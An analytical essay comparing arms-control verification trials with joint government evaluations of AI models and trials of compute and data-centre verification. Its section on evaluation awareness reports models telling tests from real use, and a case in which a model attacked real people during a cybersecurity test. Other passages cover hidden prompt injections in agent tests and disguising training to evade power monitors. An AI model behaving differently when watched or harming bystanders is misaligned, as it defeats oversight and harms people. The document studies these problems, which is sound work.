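
Every trial in the table that preceded a treaty in force supported a treaty text that already existed, at least in draft. The Joint Verification Experiment fits this explanation best, because negotiators had a signed treaty that still needed a verification protocol and could base its rules on their experience at the test sites. After Field Test 34, there were no negotiations that could use the results.

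The seismic trials fit this explanation worst. The first two took place when there was no draft treaty, yet negotiators later adopted much of their design. The treaty has not entered into force, even though its text was finished. A draft is also partly a sign of political will, since governments that have drafted 400 pages together have already shown some interest in agreeing.

Official sponsorship explains less of the difference. The Black Sea experiment fits this explanation best, because its American organisers were private and their government opposed the measurement and did not change its position afterwards. The warhead dismantlement trials fit worst, because governments have sponsored them throughout without a resulting treaty in force. Private scientists also set up the seismic stations in Kazakhstan in 1986, a year before Soviet negotiators invited official American measurements.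 An official sponsor can provide things that a private group can't, such as classified yields or negotiators who will write the rules, but it may not intend to use them for a treaty.

### How much the method exposes

Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that arms control fails when monitoring good enough to detect cheating also exposes too much. The condition given earlier from their model sets a minimum level of openness, below which the host would be tempted to cheat. A second condition sets a maximum. Call the monitoring state A and the host B. Let *W* be what A expects if it breaks the deal and exploits what its inspectors have learned, in a war or an arms race. Let *X* be what B expects from the next period onwards if it expels the inspectors and arms openly. If the issues in dispute are worth 1 in each period, a deal can hold only if

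1 + *δW* + *X* ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

The right side is the value of the issues over all time, and the 1 on the left is the current period. Suppose, with invented figures, that *δ* is 0.9, so the total value is 10, and that *X* is 3. The deal survives only if *W* is at most about 6.7. If inspections would raise what a conflict is worth to A from 6 to 7, the deal fails, however well they detect cheating.

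An agreement is possible only if verifying it requires no more openness than governments will accept. Weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods require more openness, because inspectors have to visit more places more often. Governments will accept less if they keep other secrets at the same sites. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which requires large and recognisable plants, with a ban on making the material into weapons. A government could make the weapons at many military bases and disguise the work as testing conventional explosives.

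Of the trials, Field Test 34 fits this explanation best, since no level of access both satisfied the inspectors and protected the designs. The 1988 experiment also fits fairly well, because the two governments learned they could work at each other's sites without unacceptable losses.

The model fits the comprehensive test ban worst. In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring exposes no useful secrets, however tempting it is to cheat. The test ban's monitoring stations reveal little of military value beyond whether somebody has tested a weapon, yet the treaty is not in force. But the model includes only two states, both of which would gain by avoiding the cost of arming. It does not account for the requirement that 44 listed states ratify the treaty, or for senators who think their country may need to test again.

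The naval withdrawals of 1991 are also hard to explain with the theory, since both sides made them without inspections. Coe and Vaynman could answer that both sides were less tempted to cheat as the Cold War ended. That is plausible, but it means politics had changed what the two governments needed from verification.

### The 1987 missile treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It required their countries to destroy about 2,700 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty entered into force less than six months later and allowed far more intrusive inspection than either side had accepted before.

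*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the American inspection agency, gives the details. From 1 July 1988, ten-person American teams had 60 days to inspect 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites. Each country could also station up to 30 people outside one of the other's missile plants to watch the gates around the clock, for as long as 13 years. The two sides had the right to more than 340 inspections in the first full year.

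Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency five weeks after signing the INF Treaty. The agency scheduled mock inspections for spring 1988, but these could only train staff, because negotiators had already finished the treaty's text. The nearest joint precedent was a 1986 agreement among 35 states, which let four-person teams observe large military exercises. This was poor practice for inspecting missile factories, and governments carried out only five such inspections in 1987, one of them American.

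Negotiators dealt with the risk to secrets by changing the inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and almost anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States sought access to only one production plant. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

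Coe and Vaynman treat this as a case in which both sides came to see the conflict between transparency and security as mild. The change in procedures supports their view. The change in Soviet thinking is harder to interpret, because Gorbachev wanted an agreement and so had a reason to dismiss his generals' fears. Either way, the two rivals agreed on intrusive inspection without first holding a joint trial. The treaty may then have served as a trial for the next one. In spring 1988 American officials told Congress that it was a precursor to START, which would need more complex verification.

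### The biological weapons visits

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no verification system. Government experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and the parties then set up a group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. Meanwhile, some governments held practice visits to laboratories and factories.

*The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) describes three of these trials, which their organisers reported to the negotiators in July 1996. Canada held one at a defence research establishment and concluded that comparing different records was the best way to clear up discrepancies. Britain and Brazil jointly visited the Butantan Institute in São Paulo and reported that even a short visit taught inspectors much more about the site than its written declaration did, without harming commercial interests.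 Australia tried a routine inspection at a biotechnology company, where inspectors saw a random selection of production records. Australia judged that such inspections would significantly deter violations, but the trial does not appear to have tested this, since Pearson mentions no attempt to deceive the inspectors.

*Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2011) reports that the United States concluded from its trial inspections in 1995 and 1996 that losing information was a problem, while British trials suggested that managed access could offset the loss. Both conclusions could be right, since the governments may have inspected different kinds of site. But each conclusion also matched what that government later wanted. Britain pushed for managed access in the protocol, and the United States rejected the draft.

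*Visits* (Pearson, 1999) reports that by October 1999 most of the negotiating states accepted a package of visits. They still disagreed about whether inspectors could choose from all declared sites or only from biodefence facilities and laboratories with the highest level of containment. The second option would have covered about 90 sites, 68 of them in Western countries. The draft offered annual limits of 30, 75 or 140 visits, and inspectors would normally spend no more than two days at a randomly chosen site.

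On 25 July 2001, after six and a half years of talks, the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the biological weapons protocol. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and that the list changed constantly. He said inspectors would see a small sample of an almost arbitrary selection of facilities, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, and would put trade secrets and biodefence work at risk. He added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield "useful, accurate, or complete information".

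Mahley's last claim, that no amount of access would be enough for inspectors to be sure of detecting cheating, goes further than Coe and Vaynman's argument. They assume that inspectors with enough access will always detect cheating, so the obstacle is what else the inspectors would learn.

In 1999 Congress required a thorough assessment of on-site inspections for biological weapons, including experiments, but the government had not carried it out five years later, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report from the Washington research institute CSIS. The report contains plans for five-day trial inspections drawn up by senior scientists from the drug and biotechnology industries, who believed that inspectors could check a plant without taking its trade secrets. Chemical weapons inspections provided some support for this view. The General Accounting Office had found that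 the first seven American companies inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention were generally able to protect confidential information, though it warned against generalising from so few.

The industry scientists also rated the protocol poorly, giving it a "D" because it allowed too few inspectors and too short a tour of the site, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project. Mahley may have been right that the draft would detect little, but his claim that no changes could rescue it was much weaker. Washington was also not the only obstacle, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* reported before the last session that China and Iran had declined to endorse the draft as a basis for negotiation.

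The biological talks failed even though they had official trials, a detailed draft and the support of most participants. This suggests that a text or an official sponsor is not enough to bring a treaty into force. The failure fits the argument about secrets fairly well, because almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work and many hold valuable commercial information.

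### The number of states that must agree

The comprehensive test ban best supports this explanation. It has 179 ratifications, which would have met the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for entry into force long ago, but any of 44 named states can block it by not ratifying. The biological weapons talks had a similar weakness, since about 55 states were trying to reach consensus.

The rule for entry into force seems to matter more than the number of participants, and a trial cannot change that rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest exception to the pattern that treaties with fewer participants do better, because it took effect only four years after 130 states had signed it. Field Test 34 and the Black Sea experiment served proposals that needed the consent of only two governments, yet neither was followed by a treaty in force. An easier rule, however, could let a test ban take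 effect without the main nuclear powers.

### The selection problem

Even if most trials were followed by treaties, the trials might not have caused them. Governments already close to an agreement are more likely to admit each other's inspectors and pay for a trial. They are also more likely to sign and ratify a treaty, with or without a trial.

Trials can appear to make treaties more likely even when they have no effect, if governments already close to agreement hold more of them. Suppose that governments are close to agreement in 50 of 100 negotiations. They hold trials in 40 of those 50, and half of the negotiations produce treaties, both among those with trials and among those without. In the other 50 negotiations, the governments are far apart. They hold trials in ten, and one in ten negotiations produces a treaty, again both with and without trials. In total, 21 of the 50 negotiations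 with trials lead to treaties, compared with nine of the 50 without, so trials appear to more than double the chance of a treaty.

Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that much of the discussion of arms control concerns how rivals can prove compliance without exposing themselves to espionage, but that a prior question is why they negotiate at all. Comparing trials cannot answer that question if most governments that hold them have already decided to negotiate.

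Selection can also make trials look less useful than they are. Governments may skip a trial when they are confident of agreeing, as they did with the 1987 missile treaty, and hold one when the problem is especially hard, as with warheads. A government that does not want a treaty can also use trials to postpone a decision. There is no good way to tell how far this bias offsets the opposite one.

A trial's effects are easier to trace within a single case. Random selective access went from British trials into the Chemical Weapons Convention, the test ban's list of primary seismic stations came largely from the third network trial, and negotiators drew on the 1988 experiment for the 1990 protocol. It is reasonable to say that these trials each improved the rules or made them easier to put into practice.

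There is much less evidence that a trial has made an unwilling government want a treaty. The best candidate is the private seismic project of 1986, but Gorbachev already wanted a test ban, and the project did not persuade Reagan to join him.

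## Joint evaluations of AI models by governments, 2024 to 2026

Governments began testing AI models together in 2024. They had no treaty to prepare for, so their position was roughly that of the seismologists in Geneva in 1976. They have done most of this work through a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and evaluate advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members (UK AISI, 2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

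| Joint exercise | Results published | Participants | What the teams tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages |
| Languages | February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
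| Agents | January 2026 | The same nine | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity |

China does not belong to the network, and no Chinese institute is listed as a participant in any of these exercises. The agent exercise included tasks in Mandarin, but China did not help run them. The United States also did not take part in the last two exercises, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and the report on the agent exercise.

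### The same test with different scores

In a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. They wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama, so they used public tests that were already too easy for good models. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

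The American team measured the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems at 96.4 per cent, the British team at 94.8 and the Singaporean team at 89.9. The teams shared their code and logs, reviewed the model's answers together, and traced the gap to two settings, one for how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and one for how long an answer the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. Under a treaty limit of 93 per cent, Singapore would at first have found the model within the limit, while the other two teams would have found it over.

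The reading test produced a larger gap, although nobody had made a mistake. The model had to answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage held no answer. It scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. The American team had spent more time refining its instructions to the model and had told it to reason step by step. Such a score is therefore a lower limit on what a model can do, and an evaluator who puts in more effort may get a higher one.

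### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two unnamed models each worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal money or data. In a third group, the request was vague enough that the agent might send private information to the wrong person. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not do real damage.

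The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. These rates measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. With 156 tasks and a single run, a model with a true pass rate of 46 per cent could easily score from 38 to 54, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

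The teams also tested whether AI models could do the marking. They used two models as judges. One disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent, again depending on the language. The judges were usually too lenient. One task asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified it as harmless. But the human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

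Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part, with two other models and 119 tasks. They gave each model ten attempts at every task. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49 per cent of tasks, and the other did so on 57 per cent. A limit on hacking ability would therefore have to specify the number of attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding in one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

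*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which is the figure that matters for an attacker who can keep trying.

Changing the instructions or removing a tool made little difference in these tests. One model kept running out of its text allowance on the harder tasks, but doubling the allowance hardly improved its success rate. In the pilot's reading test, however, instructions seem to have mattered a good deal, so evaluators cannot assume that a setting that matters little in one test will matter little in another.

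Some institutes have also worked in pairs. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents could do ordinary office and customer service tasks without leaking data.

### American and British tests before release

The United States and Britain have gone further than the network by testing a company's model before its public release. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two countries' institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its biological, cyber and software abilities and the strength of its safeguards. Anthropic released the model in October 2024, and the institutes shared their results in November. The institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", which covered more ground than two identical sets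 would have but gave each team less chance to catch the other's errors.

Such tests need the company's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had done so, as Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The institute tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

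### What the diplomacy of late 2026 commits anyone to

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The two sides agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

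The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

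The two governments have committed to talk and to keep a line of communication open, but they have not agreed to test, declare or limit anything. The Wyoming memorandum of 1989, by contrast, listed the data each side had to declare.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

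- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact is only a proposal and does not bind even Britain. The British institute has promised to publish new international standards, but only for discussion. Britain also intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The choice of forum still matters because China belongs to the G20 but not to the network of institutes. The aim of independent checking is also closer to verification than anything in the American and Chinese texts.

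### How the evaluations compare with the arms trials

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions against a limit of 150 kilotons, using methods whose errors they could estimate. The joint AI evaluations did not involve rival governments or test models against an agreed limit, and most did not estimate their errors.

The participating governments are mostly on good terms, so the exercises resemble LETTERPRESS, the four-country rehearsal at a British air base, more than the Joint Verification Experiment. Friendly teams working on a public model could share code until their scores matched. American and Chinese teams working on unreleased models would first have to decide what the other side might learn from their code and logs. Within each country, the conflict between host and inspector is mainly one between a company and its evaluators.

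Participants have not agreed on any score that a model must not exceed. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. The seismologists in Geneva had no draft treaty at first either, but they knew that a ban would cover nuclear explosions. AI evaluators do not know which abilities or kinds of behaviour an agreement would cover, or whether it would instead limit computing power, which would require checking chips and data centres.

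Calibration is the hardest of the three to provide. After the pilot teams had fixed their settings, their mathematics scores agreed to within two percentage points. This shows that the teams were measuring the same thing, but not how a test score relates to the harm a model could do. Seismologists had a similar problem relating magnitude to yield, and solved it using explosions of known size. Evaluators have no set of models whose danger they already know. Real incidents will provide some evidence, but only after harm has occurred.

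### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result. By contrast, a nuclear device releases the same energy whether or not anyone is watching, although a host might muffle the explosion or build a dummy warhead.

Seah and colleagues report that in the English tasks of the agent exercise alone, annotators noticed at least seven cases in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. At the user's request, one agent invented a false identity and applied for a US social security number, while advising that people should use "such simulations responsibly". Unrealistic tools explained many of these cases, but not all.

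In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company, to see whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. In similar work on newer models, UK AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7. But every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use when asked to, so the institute could not rule out that they behave differently outside tests.

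In December 2026 the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 per cent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

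In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) stresses that a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. In its audit, Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the effect made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

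A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes a Gemini model that avoided unethical actions when it suspected a trap, but the post mainly warns that recognising a contrived situation can also make a model behave worse. A government test in July 2026 showed how serious this can be. During the British institute's cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's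 reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, evaluators can measure a rate of misbehaviour well below the real one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but in only 2 per cent of the tests it recognises, and that it recognises 96 per cent of tests. Evaluators will measure a rate of 2.3 per cent. More tests of the same kind will make them more certain of the wrong figure, just as averaging more seismic readings could not correct a mistaken estimate of the bias for Semipalatinsk.

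More realistic tests help reduce evaluation awareness. When UK AISI simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company, models considered much less often that they might be in a test. But the most realistic material is a company's own code and records, which it would probably be reluctant to show a foreign government. Evaluation awareness therefore worsens the old conflict between assurance and secrecy, because the host must expose more to make a test convincing.

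### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two companies gave outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

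Under managed access in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host hides its secrets from inspectors, whereas a company that redacts a report has already let the evaluators see what it removes. The evaluators can therefore make a better informed judgement than a chemical weapons inspector might, but readers have to trust that judgement without seeing all the evidence, and they cannot tell whether a passage was removed to protect a trade secret or to hide a problem. Chemical weapons inspectors report how far the host cooperated, and evaluators could similarly state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

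The larger difference is that any party to the Convention can demand an inspection, whereas the AI companies chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them. Neither a competitor nor a foreign government can have METR inspect a company. The arrangement looks stronger than managed access for checking a company's own claims, but it would do little for a rival state that suspected a secret project.

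Preparing records for outsiders has already helped one company find an incident it had missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, it found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search, of about 481 million records, found no others as serious.

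### A first step or a substitute

The case for joint evaluations is that the AI institutes, like the seismologists, may be developing methods that negotiators can later adopt. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reports that members of the network reached a preliminary consensus on good practice in automated evaluations after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The pilot also showed why it is better to find errors before a dispute. Three friendly teams had to compare code to explain a gap of six percentage points, which rivals in a dispute could mistake for deceit. China and the United States could reasonably start with an exercise on a downloadable model with public tests, since it would reveal few secrets.

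One objection to joint evaluations is that evaluators also learn from each other how to get more out of a model. That is harmless in a reading test, but in a test of cyberattacks or biological weapons, a team that shared its instructions would pass on a method as well as a score. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, monitoring would then improve the other side's prospects in a conflict. The network has mostly avoided this risk by using public tests, so its exercises provide little evidence of whether rivals could safely evaluate each other's best models. Before risking a new model, two governments could record what leaks from an evaluation of an older one, as specialists did in Field Test 34.

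The other objection is that testing can take the place of limits, as van der Vink and Paine argued about CORRTEX. There is no evidence comparable to the admissions of American officials in 1988 that governments are using AI evaluations to delay, and Burnham's proposal is some evidence that they are not. But evaluations could cause delay unintentionally, since a government that tests models can appear to be managing the risk even if no result would oblige it to act. Seah and colleagues state that the results of the agent exercise were not its main purpose, which was sensible while teams were still learning how to run the tests. An exercise would more clearly be a step towards an agreement if the participants said beforehand what result would worry them and how they would respond.

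## Trials of hardware and data centre verification for AI agreements

An AI agreement could limit the computing power that goes into a model instead of the model's behaviour. Inspectors would then measure chips and electricity, so it would matter less that models can recognise a test. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons for focusing on compute, including that the most advanced models require it and that it is easy to detect. Developers of these models have roughly doubled the compute they use for training every six months for a decade. They keep it in large data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

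*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, track AI chips and check what they were doing. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and whether anyone was using them for a large training run, which builds a model, or only for inference, which means running a finished one. They would also need to know whether hosts had accurately declared the work their chips had done.

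### Locating chips

The main method for locating a chip relies on the speed of light. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes a time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* cannot exceed

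*d* = *ct*/2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A host can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

Engineers have demonstrated location verification with Nvidia's H100 chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia could add the feature to existing chips through a software update. The method depends on a secret key stored in the chip, which somebody with physical access might extract. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by quirks of its hardware instead, and reports re-identifying up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests. Location checks, however accurate, do not show what a chip is being used for.

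### Recognising a training run

Some of the evidence could come from the chips themselves. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, existing chips can prove that they are genuine, and a feature called confidential computing lets outsiders confirm which code is running in a protected part of the chip. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data without revealing the data to each other. He thinks the approach is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against the United States or China, because its designers did not have attackers that strong in mind.

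A chip's routine readings, such as its temperature, memory use and power, provide a cruder record. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings once a second from nine models of GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and then improved their detector. The method works only if the host cannot falsify the readings.

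Inspectors could avoid that problem by using their own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, then 680 of disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but built his detector from recordings of permitted work alone. It flagged anything that looked different, so it did not depend on guessing how a host might cheat. He recorded ordinary and disguised training only to test it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured the power supply of a whole data centre, where a meter is easier to install and guard. They looked for the rhythm of training, in which thousands of chips compute and then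 exchange results about once a second.

| Test | Hardware | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models | 98.2% of all work classified correctly | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% of all work classified correctly | 48–88% on the hardest case, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second samples detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
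| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of runs detected | At least 87% detected over a day in the hardest case |

Three of the four tests used real chips, but the one most like a treaty inspection was a simulation. Hiding also took extra time or compute. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's test slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the strongest disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. A host that needs twice the compute to cheat has less reason to try, even if it might succeed.

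False alarms may be a greater obstacle than missed training. Rahman and Tajdari's detector mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 such monitors would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though the rate is uncertain because it rests on a single alarm. Kimpson and colleagues accept a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each five-minute observation, or about three false alarms a day at each site. When they judge a whole day's data together, the rate falls to one in 1,000.

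Kimpson's approach also requires a complete and uncorrupted recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. If the host has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors can catch some of these failures, but not all, by running a known training job and checking that the monitor flags it.

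### Checking declared work by re-running it

Power readings can suggest that a chip is training a model, but not which model or on what data. A host could declare those details, and inspectors could then repeat part of the computation. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the steps:

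1. Devices on the data centre's network cables copy the traffic and reduce it to hashes, short codes that identify the data without revealing them.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the host keeps the original data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own site.
4. Those computers repeat the work and report only an agreed result, such as whether it matched the declaration.

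This is an information barrier like those designed for warheads, and it has the same problem that both sides must trust the equipment. Cankaya proposes that each side's own computers do the work separately and compare results before anything leaves the room. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for the network device, in which simple optical splitters let the host see everything the inspectors receive.

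Inspectors would not need to repeat much of the work, because each random check raises their chance of finding at least one false record. With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that falsified one record in 1,000, however large the site. The checks would cover only data that crossed the monitored cables. The network device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, but would not directly stop the work. Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device when they published, though they expected that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

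Repeating AI work exactly is hard because tiny rounding differences can change a model's output. In one experiment, a model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times, even with randomness turned off. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had the host and inspector use the same random numbers, and more than 98 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) then matched. From 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a compressed version of it. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different chips. These experiments concerned inference, whereas the draft agreement would limit training.

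Inspectors might also ask a host to erase its machines, to show that they held no undeclared model. The host would fill the memory with data that the inspectors specify. The inspectors would then request random pieces of that data, which the host must return faster than it could recalculate them. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates from tests on H200 hardware that this would take 43 minutes for one unit of a newer Nvidia system, or more than 24 hours with the disks included.

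### Inspectors and whistle-blowers

People may notice violations that sensors miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent sources of evidence: features in the chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistle-blowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three are closest to ready, since governments already use them in other fields. Nobody has an error rate for their use in verifying AI agreements, and Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

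They expect that hosts will be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report Harack co-wrote at Oxford, is more optimistic and finds that inspectors could verify some agreements with existing hardware. The two assessments are compatible if the first agreements require little. For an agreement that a major power would gain a lot by breaking, the test results support the more cautious assessment.

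### Friendly tests and the example of 1988

Researchers carried out all of these tests on equipment they owned or rented, or with willing partners. The most demanding arrangement is probably the one described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid, a start-up, is installing verification equipment at a government-funded research institute whose computers are doing real work. The institute attacks the equipment without showing Lucid its plans beforehand, and the two agreed on rules for publication before testing began. This gives the attackers more independence than the hosts had at Jülich or in the British-Norwegian exercises. But the institute wants the equipment to improve, so its position still differs from that of a rival government protecting its own secrets.

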